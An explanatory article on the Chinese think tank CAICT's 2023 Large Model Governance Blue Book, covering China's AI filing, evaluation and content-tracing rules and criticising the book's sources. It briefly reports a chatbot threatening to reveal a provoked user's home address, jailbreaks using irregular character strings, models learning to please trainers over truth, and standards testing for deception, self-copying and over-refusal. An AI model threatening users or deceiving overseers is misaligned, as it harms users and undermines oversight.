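# CAICT's 2023 Large Model Governance Blue Book and its AI governance reports

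## CAICT and the Chinese rules in force by November 2023

The *Large Model Governance Blue Book* is a Chinese report on how governments regulate large AI models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry, published it in November 2023 with a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The book surveys the risks of large models and the rules that other governments were writing for them, describes the regulatory tools China already had, and ends with advice to the Chinese government. It is not law, but it is of interest because it appeared three months after China's rules for generative AI (systems that produce text, pictures, sound or video) took effect, and because CAICT's experts had worked closely with the regulator behind those rules.

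### The institute

CAICT, formerly the Chinese Academy of Telecommunications Research, is an institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). DigiChina's *Knowledge Base* (2018), a reference work from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, reports that CAICT certified equipment in the government's 5G trials and that its experts contributed to legislation such as the Cybersecurity Law.

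In its 2021 service catalogue, *产品服务导册*, CAICT says it had helped to draft 17 national-level documents and 112 ministry documents since 2013. The Chinese phrase, roughly "took the lead in supporting the drafting", doesn't specify how much of any text its staff wrote. The catalogue also offers clients tests of "trustworthy AI", grading of AI systems, and advice on standards and industrial planning. CAICT therefore has a stake in rules that call for testing, which is relevant when its reports recommend more testing.

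CAICT reaches AI companies mainly through the AI Industry Alliance, which it founded. It serves as the alliance's secretariat, and its president, Yu Xiaohui, is also the alliance's secretary-general, according to IT之家's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025), a trade-press report. Through the alliance, CAICT can gather companies to draft evaluation methods and voluntary commitments.

*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describes Chinese AI rulemaking as a "policy funnel" with four layers: events in the world, Communist Party ideology, a "world of ideas" in which scholars, companies and journalists argue, and finally the bureaucracy. CAICT belongs to the third layer, where Sheehan considers it particularly influential. The regulator had reason to want outside expertise. In the first meetings about entries for its algorithm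 registry, company representatives reportedly had to explain their systems through metaphors and simplified language because the officials knew so little about the technology. Regulators had also sought help earlier with deepfakes. Between 2017 and 2020, according to Carnegie Endowment (2024), they took stopgap measures and asked policy analysts and government-adjacent technical bodies to explore the options.

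DigiChina interprets CAICT's white papers partly as an effort by MIIT to assert a role in technologies that several parts of the party-state compete over. A recommendation in one of them may show outsiders what MIIT's side of the government would like, but it does not commit MIIT, let alone the other agencies, to a policy.

### The Blue Book and its predecessors

A CAICT white paper (白皮书) or blue book (蓝皮书) is a research report, whereas a British white paper, such as the one on AI from March 2023, normally sets out what the government intends to do. CAICT produces many of these reports. Its *Collection of 2023 white papers* has entries for December 2023 alone on 5G, broadband, digital governance, Web3 and low-carbon industry. The colour does not indicate legal rank, and CAICT uses the labels loosely. CAICT and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *大模型治理蓝皮报告* (2023), subtitled "From Rules to Practice",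 is a "blue report" on its cover and a "blue book" in its page headers.

That cover lists as authors CAICT's Policy and Economics Institute and the Key Laboratory of Intelligent Algorithm Security at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology. It does not name a ministry. The pairing makes sense because the first does policy research and the second's parent institute builds some of the technology under discussion, including a program that traces a text to the model that generated it. The two institutions hold the copyright, and in the preface they offer their findings as a "useful reference" for society.

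The book has 68 numbered pages, the last of which holds only CAICT's address, and six chapters:

1. the importance of large models and their typical risks;
2. the emerging framework for governing them;
3. four core issues: data, intellectual property, ethics and online content;
4. recent developments in the United States, the European Union, Britain and international organisations;
5. China's main tools, namely filing before release, evaluation during operation and tracing of content afterwards;
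6. suggestions for improving the Chinese system.

The last two chapters, which deal most directly with China, take up only about 13 pages. The book uses "large model" (大模型) to mean a language model pretrained on huge amounts of text, with a very large number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), but much of the discussion also covers systems that generate images, sound and video.

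The department wrote the Blue Book quickly while working on several reports. A month later, the Policy and Economics Institute and another CAICT institute completed CAICT's *Research Report on Governance Modernization in the Digital Age* (2023), which covers the use of large models in government. Some passages are nearly identical in the two reports, including the survey figures on ChatGPT in Japanese workplaces.

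CAICT had been writing about AI for some years by November 2023. Its white paper on AI-generated content came out before the launch of ChatGPT and dealt mainly with consumer applications, according to CSIS's *Original Source* page on the institute. Two other works matter more for the Blue Book, and CAICT still listed both among its foundations in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026). The Trustworthy AI White Paper of 2021 proposed turning ethical principles into properties engineers can build into a system and test, such as reliability, transparency and data protection. The AI Safety Framework proposed a structure to help AI companies raise their security capabilities step by step and choose technical protections. CAICT dates the framework to 2022, though an edition from December 2020 exists. Wei Liang, Wei Wei and colleagues wrote that edition, *人工智能安全框架* (2020), under the guidance of MIIT's cybersecurity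 bureau, with Baidu, Tencent and the security company 360 among the contributors.

CAICT's AI white paper of April 2022, *人工智能白皮书* (2022), names trustworthiness, technical innovation and engineering as the three dimensions along which AI would develop. It identifies the next task as building abstract governance principles into every stage of an AI system's life. "From Rules to Practice" continues this approach, but by 2023 there were binding rules to put into practice.

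### The regulator, the ministry and the rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, whose core business is controlling online content, wrote most of those rules. Sheehan describes its regular procedure as drafting a regulation, often with experts from think tanks under other ministries, and then bringing in those ministries to co-sign the final text. The CAC also runs the filing systems. *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan's 2026 guide to the bureaucracy, labels the CAC "The Regulator" and MIIT "Tech Support". MIIT co-signs the CAC's AI regulations, leads on industrial uses of AI, and does much of the technical work through subordinate bodies such as CAICT, which help to set standards and carry out tests. The Blue Book therefore largely describes the CAC's tools rather than those of MIIT, CAICT's parent.

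China had no general AI law in November 2023, though the State Council, China's cabinet, had announced in June that it would prepare a draft. The CAC and its partners governed particular kinds of service through regulations that rank below a law passed by the legislature. These regulations repeatedly place the heaviest duties on services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability", meaning those that could shape what people think or bring them together to act.

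The term "security assessment" goes back to 2017 rules on new technologies and applications in internet news services, which required an official check known in the trade as the "double-new assessment". Provisions issued in 2018 (the Blue Book gives no month) developed the requirement and used the term in their title. The Blue Book identifies the content of information as the central concern of these assessments. Large models therefore entered a system whose designers had worried first about what reaches the public, and only later about other aspects of how a model behaves.

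The CAC, MIIT, the police ministry and the market regulator issued the next set of rules, on recommendation algorithms, on 31 December 2021, and they took effect in March 2022. Sheehan traces them to a 2017 party backlash against news apps from ByteDance, TikTok's owner, that used algorithms to decide what each user saw. The text was expanded to address other grievances as it moved through the bureaucracy. The rules bar excessive price discrimination, protect delivery workers whose schedules are set by an algorithm, and let users switch off personalised recommendations. Their most lasting product was the algorithm registry. Developers of algorithms that meet the public-opinion test must tell the CAC how they train and deploy them, name the datasets, and complete a security self-assessment. The CAC then publishes a shortened version of each successful filing.

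China issued its deep synthesis provisions on 25 November 2022, and they took effect in January 2023. "Deep synthesis" is the Chinese legal term for generating or altering text, images, audio or video by algorithm. Tencent promoted it as a milder word than "deepfake". The provisions require real-name registration of users and a filing in the existing registry. Synthetic content that might mislead the public must carry a "conspicuous label in a reasonable position". OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the provisions were issued. On paper, the provisions already covered most generative AI, but CAC officials judged them insufficient because they were designed around faked faces and voices.

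**Generative AI, 2023.** In April 2023 the CAC published a draft that would have required providers to ensure that their training data and their models' output were true and accurate. No developer of a language model could promise that, because such models sometimes produce false statements. After a lively public debate, the CAC and six other departments issued the considerably softer final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in July. Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* compares the two versions. The draft gave providers three months to retrain a model that produced forbidden content, while the final text drops the deadline and accepts other methods, such as filtering. The final text also replaces the duty to prevent false information with a duty to increase transparency and reduce harmful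 falsehoods.

The scope also narrowed. The Interim Measures apply to services for the public and exempt research, development and uses that do not face the public, so a company can train a model and use it internally without coming under them. The Measures treat everyone who offers a service as a "provider", whether the company built the underlying model or only an application on top of it, and have no separate provisions for open-source models. Asia Society criticises both choices, arguing that a developer who gives a model away knows little about what others do with it.

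Article 7 requires providers to use training data and foundation models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and comply with the Personal Information Protection Law. Article 8 requires them to write clear, workable rules for annotating training data, train their annotators, and check samples of the work for accuracy. The Interim Measures also require providers to tell the public when images and video are machine-generated, by labelling them under the deep synthesis provisions. Generated content must also conform to "core socialist values".

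Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a provider whose generative AI service has public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability to carry out a security assessment under existing state rules and to file its algorithm under the 2021 recommendation provisions. The article creates no new procedure, and it does not mention the separate filing of generative AI services that the CAC also came to operate. The Interim Measures are less strict about other dangers. For example, they forbid discrimination by algorithms but leave companies to audit themselves.

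The Blue Book's paraphrase of Article 17 replaces "generative AI services" with "large model services". This obscures the fact that the duty applies to services available to the public, so a large model that is not offered to the public is not covered.

### The Global AI Governance Initiative

President Xi Jinping put forward the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme, according to CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024). The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) is a diplomatic document that lists principles for all countries and imposes no obligations on companies. It calls for testing and assessment according to levels of risk, "agile governance", human control over AI at all times, and systems that people can review, monitor and trace. It also calls for a larger voice for developing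 countries and supports talks at the United Nations on an international institution for AI. It opposes "exclusive groups" and the disruption of the AI supply chain through "unilateral coercive measures", wording that fits China's objections to American export controls.

The Blue Book appeared within weeks, and its preface cites both Xi and the Initiative. The preface repeats almost word for word Xi's call for AI that is more "secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable", in the official English. It then presents China's filing, evaluation and tracing as the practical side of the same programme, a "Chinese solution" for the world. The book and the Initiative also share the term "agile governance", meaning regulation by general principles and quick, revisable measures in close contact with companies, but this was already among the principles that a government expert committee issued in 2019.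 The book matches the Initiative most closely on international questions. Its final pages repeat the calls for help to developing countries and for an intergovernmental body on AI, but leave out the complaint about supply chains.

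## What the Blue Book says about risk and about regulation around the world

### Four levels of risk

The Blue Book sorts the risks of large models into four levels: the technology itself, individuals, companies and society. The first technical risk it lists is "hallucination", a model's tendency to produce fluent but false statements. A model chooses its words by probability, so it can answer confidently even when it has little basis for the answer. Attackers can also bypass a model's safeguards, for example by adding an irregular string of characters to a forbidden request, which the model then answers.

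At the individual level, the book covers bias, damage to people's dignity, excessive reliance on chatbots, and "AI companions" that may weaken human relationships and influence users' values. In one example, ChatGPT produced a story that Jonathan Turley, an American law professor, had sexually harassed students on a class trip to Alaska, although there had been no such trip or accusation. The book presents this as malicious use of a model, but it mentions no malicious user, and the story was actually a hallucination.

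The main dangers for companies are leaks of personal data and trade secrets, and copyright lawsuits. The book cites Korean press reports that employees in Samsung's semiconductor division broke the rules on entering data into ChatGPT several times within 20 days of getting access to it.

The Blue Book predicts that society will face job losses, a wider gap between rich and poor countries, and more fraud and political interference through deepfakes. It cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI will strongly affect 46% of administrative work and 44% of legal work in the United States. It also describes an experiment in which a self-driving system misread a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit after researchers added faint noise to the image. This is a weakness of image recognition, and the book doesn't explain how it relates to large models.

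Most of these risks were familiar outside China. The list omits the risk that models could help people make chemical or biological weapons, which the Blue Book mentions only later, as a concern of the American government. The list also omits the risk that a state could misuse large models against its own people.

### Loss of control and value alignment

The Blue Book discusses loss of control in two places. The first is its list of technical risks, which covers "emergence", the appearance in large models of abilities that small models lack and that nobody specifically trained. Nobody can say at what size these abilities will appear, so the book calls them sudden, unpredictable and uncontrollable. It then cites warnings from AI researchers that a powerful enough model, if poorly controlled, could surpass human intelligence, become the dominant force on Earth and cause a catastrophe.

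The only example is on a much smaller scale. A user deliberately provoked ChatGPT, which threatened to reveal the user's IP and home addresses and damage their reputation. The story closely resembles February 2023 press reports about Microsoft's Bing chatbot. The threat, though alarming, does not show an ability that appears only above a certain model size.

The Blue Book discusses loss of control a second time in its section on ethics, which opens by calling escape from human control the "typical ethical risk" of large models. It again attributes this risk to emergence, but the result it describes here is content that conflicts with human values, and its case study is an American healthcare algorithm that underestimated the needs of Black patients. The book thus uses "loss of control" for everything from a biased answer to the end of human dominance, and it spends far more space on the milder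 end of that range.

Its remedy is value alignment, which means making a system's abilities and behaviour match human values, real intentions, interests and ethical principles. Developers are first to remove harmful material from the training data. During training, they are to use human feedback and study how the model reaches its answers. Once they have a working model, they are to test it with their own attacks and filter its output.

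The book explains one training method in detail, reinforcement learning from human feedback:

1. Developers train a base model to predict the correct output for a given input.
2. Human trainers rank the model's outputs by quality or correctness.
3. Developers use these judgments to adjust the model through reinforcement learning, a technique that rewards preferred behaviour.
4. They repeat the collection of feedback and the reinforcement learning.

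This account leaves out the separate "reward model" that makes the method practical. Developers usually train it to imitate the rankings, and it can then score far more outputs than people could read. CAICT lists three weaknesses: extending the method to more complex models takes a lot of resources, trainers bring differing values to it, and keeping a system aligned over the long term remains unsolved. CAICT doesn't mention that a model may learn to produce answers its trainers like instead of true ones.

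The book also recommends interpretability, the study of why a model gives the answers it does. It argues, in part, that if a model explains its reasoning in words, developers can instruct it to reason as a sensible human would. This is a weak safeguard, because a model's explanation of its own reasoning may be wrong. The book briefly summarizes more direct methods, such as examining the activity of individual artificial neurons.

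The Blue Book's examples of alignment work in industry include an OpenAI team and datasets from Phoenix Television, a Chinese-language broadcaster. OpenAI had set up the team to solve alignment within four years, using a fifth of the company's computing power, but dissolved it in May 2024. Phoenix's datasets were intended to align AI with Chinese culture. The book treats the two projects as the same kind of effort, although OpenAI's was about controlling very capable systems and Phoenix's was about whose values a chatbot expresses. The book also claims that value alignment had entered official policy abroad, but the measures it cites, an American duty to report safety tests and a European proposal to ban live biometric identification, do not require anyone to align a model with human values.

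### Agile governance

CAICT traces the idea of agile governance to the World Economic Forum, which proposed it in 2018, and draws on a 2019 article by Xue Lan, a Chinese scholar of public policy. The argument for applying it to large models runs as follows:

1. Large models change quickly, and regulators struggle to keep up.
2. They are "black boxes", so it is hard to establish who is responsible when something goes wrong.
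3. They evolve autonomously in ways that are hard to control.
4. A regulator who checks a system once, before release, and then considers the matter settled will therefore miss later problems.

The Blue Book concludes from this that regulators should work from general principles and keep revising their measures. It says they should also step in early, before a company has invested in the wrong technology or business model, and let companies correct low-risk mistakes themselves.

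The speed of change is a good reason to keep checking a model after release. The claim that models evolve autonomously is weaker, since the chatbots of 2023 generally changed because their developers updated them. Opacity and poor control could also justify a stricter check before release, when a regulator can still prevent harm. A single approval is therefore not enough, but a regulator may still need one.

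The Blue Book's last two chapters explain that China requires services able to influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment both before launch and during operation, and that an algorithm receives its filing number only after a review. Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI, has translated these chapters as CAICT's *Blue Paper Report on Large Model Governance (2023)* (2023). The detailed requirements are fairly rigid. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated the technical document that sets them out, which the Blue Book cites in draft. The document names more than 30 specific safety risks and includes guidelines on how to answer questions about China's political system and history.

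Chinese regulators were more agile in writing the rules. They softened the Interim Measures within three months of publishing the draft, and the word "Interim" suggests that they expected to revise them. The article *Navigating China's Regulatory Approach to Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* finds a tension in the Measures between reducing risk and encouraging innovation. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, argue that Chinese policy has moved in cycles between control and growth since 2017, depending on perceptions of the country's technological and economic position. If so, regulators may relax the rules because they see China as behind, whether or not they have learned anything new about the risks.

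The Blue Book also finds agile governance in the United States, Britain and the EU. For the EU, it cites the draft AI Act's provisions for regular talks with developers and for "sandboxes", in which companies can test systems under supervision. But the same draft required high-risk systems to pass an assessment before entering the market, and the term "agile" excludes very little if it covers both the EU and China. The Blue Book's one counterexample is Canada, where a think tank had criticised the country's AI bill for lacking a clear procedure for measuring its effects and making changes.

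### Soft law, hard law and a count of initiatives

The Blue Book describes soft law as leading and hard law as setting the minimum. Soft law, such as ethical principles and industry standards, is easier to revise than statutes, and companies have more say in it. It can also fill a gap before legislation arrives, as when Canada asked companies to follow a voluntary code on generative AI until its planned law took effect. Hard law is for limits that nobody may cross. The Blue Book notes that legislation was speeding up around the world, though Singapore and India had decided to wait. It also notes that American agencies were applying older laws on consumer protection and discrimination to AI.

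The line between soft law and hard law is less clear in China. The technical document that CSET translated was meant to inform a future national standard, which would make it soft law, but CSET describes its contents as processes that Chinese companies must adopt.

CAICT cites a count by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, to show the importance of international bodies. It found that national governments launched 172 AI initiatives and international organisations launched 214. The text gives the period as 2015 to 2023, but the chart's caption starts in 2010. The international total also includes the EU, which can pass binding law, and the count gives a declaration the same weight as a statute. A few pages later, the book quotes an OECD figure of more than 800 AI policies in 69 countries and regions, so the comparison depends heavily on what counts as an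 initiative.

### The survey of governments and international bodies

The survey describes governance in the United States as moving from loose and fragmented towards systematic. It singles out President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which extended the government's concerns from bias and privacy to critical infrastructure and to chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber threats. Developers of the riskiest models had to notify the government during training and share their test results. CAICT calls this a filing system (备案), the term it also uses for China's own. The shared term makes the two systems look more alike than they were, because the order gave no agency the power to refuse a release.

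The Blue Book devotes more pages to the EU than to any other government and describes it as the leader in AI governance. Most of the discussion explains the draft AI Act and its four levels of risk, which range from banned uses such as social scoring to uses such as spam filters, which the law would not regulate. It also describes how Microsoft, Google and OpenAI lobbied to keep systems like ChatGPT out of the high-risk category, and how the European Parliament then put foundation models in a separate category.

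The Blue Book describes Britain as seeking a position between a "tough" EU and a less interventionist United States. Britain planned to rely on existing regulators and avoid heavy new legislation, and to use its November 2023 AI Safety Summit and new AI Safety Institute to become a centre of international work on safety.

The Blue Book describes the UN as an important forum for global cooperation, citing its new advisory body on AI and its call for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. It describes the G7 as concerned mainly with the economies of developed countries and with making their rules compatible. Much of the G7 passage summarises recommendations from CSIS, an American think tank, and it does not mention the code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 issued in October 2023. The Blue Book is warmer about the BRICS group of emerging economies, crediting it with "advanced governance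 experience", though it supports this mostly with a list of national strategies.

The Blue Book does not formally rank jurisdictions, but its wording puts the EU first in regulation. It also repeats a description of the American order as the most significant government action on AI so far.

All three Western projects have changed since. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024 and has been taking effect in stages, with duties for providers of general-purpose models starting in August 2025. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, and it still studies advanced models.

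### Errors and weak sources

The Blue Book is a useful record of what Chinese policy researchers were reading in 2023, but its facts need checking. It says that 17 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in July and September 2023. A month later, CAICT's *人工智能伦理治理研究报告（2023 年）* (2023), an AI ethics report from another part of the institute, gave the correct number, 15. Seven companies signed in July and eight in September. The Blue Book also refers to 11 BRICS countries, although six had only been invited and were not due to join until January 2024.

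The Blue Book states as fact that GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters and cost $63 million to train. OpenAI had not published the model's size, and the book gives no source for either number. It uses both numbers to argue that only very rich companies can keep up, so an error in either would affect a point about global inequality.

The footnotes have problems too. The book cites a February 2023 Bloomberg report for its claim that American and German banks restricted ChatGPT, but the footnote links to a November Bloomberg story about Apple's plans for text messaging. The claim may well be true, though a reader can't confirm it from the note. Seven of the 49 footnotes link to posts on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, including the notes for a White House data strategy and the Canadian code, even though both originals were public documents.

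### The official line and its limits

The preface quotes Xi Jinping and offers the world a "Chinese solution", and the book describes government as the spokesman of the public interest and the popular will. These statements place the book firmly within official policy. *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, an article from the American think tank Jamestown Foundation, argues that Beijing consistently promotes a state-centred idea of governance abroad, and these statements fit that description. But the Blue Book also gives companies a "decisive" role in putting rules into practice.

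National pride is clearest in the pages on labelling AI-generated content. The Blue Book calls China's rules forward-looking and relatively practical, and the EU's general and vague. This has some basis, because Chinese guidance already specified the position, size and wording of labels. But the book is comparing rules in use with a bill that the EU was still negotiating. It also recounts Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT without mentioning that OpenAI did not offer the service in China.

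The Blue Book describes the British summit without mentioning China's part in it, though doing so would have helped promote China. Wu Zhaohui, a Chinese vice minister, spoke at the opening and referred to Xi's initiative, according to *AI Safety in China #4*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based consultancy Concordia AI.

The Blue Book is frank about the problems with China's data. It says high-quality Chinese datasets are "especially scarce", and that the country has weaker standards, quality control and incentives for annotating Chinese text than for English. Local governments have built many data exchanges, but little trade takes place on them. The Blue Book attributes this to unclear ownership and responsibilities, and to platforms that keep their data to themselves. Its frankness is limited to shortages that hold back industry, which MIIT exists to promote, and leads naturally to requests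 for state support. It does not discuss whether political controls on information contribute to the shortage of good Chinese text.

CAICT's December 2023 report on large models in government follows a similar pattern. It counts at least 56 Chinese suppliers with products for government, only 15 of which had registered large models. CAICT admits that government data is often low-quality and that no special rules govern officials' use of AI, and it recommends starting with low-risk tasks such as drafting emails. The report's success stories warrant some caution because CAICT collected them from the industry and thanks several of the suppliers for their help.

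The report identifies four risks: data leaks, bias, unreliable output, and excessive dependence on the technology. It does not list surveillance as a risk, although it includes public security among seven uses and describes how Huawei and the city of Xi'an added a large vision model to "all cameras" to handle unusual events within minutes. In the introduction to its translation of the report, CSET argues that many Chinese local governments focus on detecting and suppressing social disturbances early, which suggests that they are using these models to "enhance and intensify China's surveillance state". CSET infers this from the governments' priorities, and the report's four case studies, which mostly concern hotlines and public services, neither confirm nor refute it.

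## Filing, evaluation and tracing: the book's tools and advice, and what became of them

In November 2023, filing was the most developed of the three tools in the Blue Book's fifth chapter, with a national website and published results.

### Filing

A company files through the CAC's website. The unit of filing is the algorithm, not the company or the product, and the filing number belongs to the algorithm. CAICT explains the procedure with Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot:

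1. Baidu's operating company enters its own details as the filing entity.
2. It describes the "ERNIE large model algorithm". The basic part of the form asks for the algorithm's name, role and field of application, a security self-assessment, and the text that the company proposes to make public. The detailed part covers the data, the model, the algorithm's strategy, its risks and the precautions against them.
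3. It links the algorithm to the products that use it, in this case the ERNIE Bot app and website.
4. Once the filing passes review, the CAC issues a number.
5. Baidu displays the number prominently in the app and on the website, with a link to the public entry.

The "role" on the form is either service provider (a company that offers the service to users) or technical supporter (one that supplies the technology behind it). Han Kun Law Offices' guide to Chinese AI rules, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), confirms that both must file deep synthesis algorithms that meet the public-opinion test.

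By November 2023 the CAC had published 151 deep synthesis filing numbers in two batches. CAICT classifies 100 of them as generative AI, 64 for service providers and 36 for technical supporters. Text generation made up 54% of the 100, and images, audio and video another 38%. Beijing, Guangdong, Zhejiang and Shanghai accounted for 87%.

The much larger numbers in recent news reports come from a different list. Since April 2024 the CAC has published its filings of generative AI services, which it handles separately from algorithm filings. A company that only uses a model that has already been filed, for example through an API, registers its application with the CAC's local branch instead. The difference between 100 and more than 1,000 therefore doesn't measure growth in filings.

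| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| End of February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| End of April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| End of June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| End of October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The first row comes from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The next two add the new entries in Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) and its sequel for March and April. The last row is from the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

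CCTV News's *2026年世界互联网大会蓝皮书发布* (2026) gives the widely reported figures of 924 filings and 573 registrations "as of June 2026", taken from an annual report by the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies. These are lower than the CAC's own count for 30 June, which was 988 and 598 according to Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The academy probably stopped counting around the start of June, since both of its figures fall between the CAC's April and June totals. The August figure of 1,112, which Zhejiang Daily's *蓝皮书里的人工智能时代新变局* (2026) reported from the launch of the same publication, is consistent with the CAC's series.

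Each total in the series equals the previous one plus the new entries, so the CAC does not seem to subtract services that have closed. The list is therefore a better record of how many services have completed the procedure than of how many are running.

The filing system now covers much more than website chatbots. In July 2026 the authorities announced filings for seven services that run on phones, including Apple Intelligence, according to Sina Tech's *关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026). The September and October batch included a service for "humanlike interaction", the Chinese regulatory term for AI companions and similar products. Filings have remained concentrated in a few places. Beijing had 30% of the national total in January 2026, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026).

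The website that Baidu used in the Blue Book's example no longer accepts filings. A CAC notice of 9 November 2026 replaced it with a single system for generative AI, algorithm, deep synthesis and blockchain filings. The new system simplifies the paperwork but does not merge the legal duties or change who has to file.

### Evaluation

Chinese security assessments grew out of concern about online content. In 2023 China had no national standard for assessing large models. The closest was a standard for assessing the security of machine-learning algorithms, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology had helped write. The AI Industry Alliance, which CAICT created, was drafting a method for large models. The Blue Book was therefore partly reporting on work by its authors' own institutions.

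CAICT criticizes the evaluations available at the time. Most tested ability rather than safety, using multiple-choice and true-or-false exam questions. Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Ant Group and CAICT itself had each built safety tests or platforms, but they shared no method or set of indicators. CAICT also complains that there are too many standards, that developers inflate their scores on rankings, and that results contradict each other. One unnamed model came tenth on the SuperCLUE ranking but near the top in a report by the consultancy IDC. The two may have measured different things, so neither was necessarily wrong, but a buyer comparing models would have learned little from them.

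A standard for safety, at least, followed quickly. TC260, China's national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, had put out a draft in October 2023, before the Blue Book appeared, and completed it in February 2024. This is the technical document that CSET translated, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. It gives companies numerical targets:

- **Training data.** A company rejects any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. People then inspect at least 4,000 random items from the training data, of which 96% must pass, and software checks at least a tenth of the data, of which 98% must pass.
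- **Answers.** The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks. It puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- **Refusals.** The company prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. In samples of at least 300 from each set, the model must refuse at least 95% of the forbidden questions and no more than 5% of the permitted ones.

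Without the limit on refusing permitted questions, a chatbot could pass by declining to discuss anything sensitive. The limit also puts pressure on companies to have their chatbots give approved answers about politics instead of refusing to answer.

Eight of the 31 risks concern content that violates "core socialist values" and nine concern discrimination. Each of these 17 needs at least 50 test questions, compared with 20 for each of the others. The document also tells companies to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help to make biological weapons, but it sets no test or pass mark for these dangers, so most of what companies measure still reflects the older concern with content.

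GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard based on the document, took effect in November 2025 and is recommended rather than mandatory. It addresses CAICT's complaint about missing safety criteria better than its complaint about inflated scores. Companies may assess themselves and write their own question banks, so they can train their models to pass. The standard also does not address competing rankings of model ability.

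Liu Xiaoxiao and Yang Guoliang (2026), two Chinese researchers on standards and science policy, found a more general shortage of standards in *中国人工智能治理政策的结构特征与优化路径*. They classified 42 Chinese policy documents issued between January 2017 and April 2024, of which 22 were laws or regulations and only six were standards or guidelines. Their sample ends just after TC260 completed its document, so it excludes standards issued in 2025.

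### Tracing

CAICT distinguishes between telling whether a person or a model produced something and telling which model produced it. A company can make both easier by putting an implicit label into its output. Alibaba, for example, was adding invisible watermarks to pictures from its image generator. Meta and the French institute INRIA had developed a method that builds the watermark into the image-generating model itself. According to CAICT, this watermark survives cropping, compression and changes of colour.

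If there is no label, a detector has to rely on statistical patterns in the content, because language models tend to produce certain words and sequences. LLMDet, a tool from the Institute of Computing Technology, compares a text with the patterns of several known models and estimates which is the most likely source. This works without the developer's help but is less certain than reading a label.

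The Blue Book reports that OpenAI's detector caught only 26% of AI-written text, while Intel claimed 96% accuracy for FakeCatcher, which looks for signs of blood flow in people's faces on video. CAICT does not mention that OpenAI had withdrawn its detector in July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

Even with Intel's 96% accuracy, most flagged videos can also be real if fakes are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 videos are fake and that the tool is right 96% of the time about both real and fake ones. It would catch 96 fakes but also flag 396 real videos, so only about one in five flagged videos would be fake. A platform could use such a tool to choose videos for closer inspection, but not to punish users automatically.

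CAICT acknowledges that labels have limits. Text is hard to watermark, companies had no common format, and existing labels traced content to its user, not to the company whose model had produced it. Detectors had to handle huge volumes of varied output from products that did not share data.

New rules have dealt with the second and third problems CAICT raised about labels, at least on paper. The CAC and three other departments issued the *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* in March 2025, which took effect on 1 September together with a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025. AI services must add a visible or audible label to content that could confuse the public. On a picture, the height of the lettering must be at least 5% of the length of the shortest side. Services must also write an implicit label into the file's metadata, giving the provider's name or code and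 a number for the content.

Social media platforms have to check this metadata when users upload files. If they find an implicit label, they tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If they find none but the user declares that AI was involved, they mark the content as possibly AI-generated. With neither a label nor a declaration, they mark it as suspected AI-generated content if they detect signs of AI.

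Metadata is easily lost, for example when someone takes a screenshot or copies and pastes text. Watermarks are harder to remove, but the Measures only encourage them. The Measures also allow a provider to supply content without a visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility, though the provider must then keep a record for at least six months. Deliberately removing labels is illegal, but someone running an open model on their own computer can avoid adding them.

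Most evidence on compliance comes from enforcement. In February 2026 the CAC was cracking down on false information that people had spread without AI labels, according to that month's issue of the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊*. Zhejiang Daily mentions further campaigns against poor labelling, missed filings and the deliberate contamination of AI data. By July, in the first phase of another campaign, the CAC had dealt with more than 14,000 offending AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information, according to the firm's July issue.

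These figures show that violations were common, but they don't measure what share of AI content carries a label, and the July totals also cover other offences. The two filing lists had 1,586 entries in total at the end of June, so most of the 14,000 products were on neither list, unless the CAC counts products very differently in its campaigns.

### The advice on legislation

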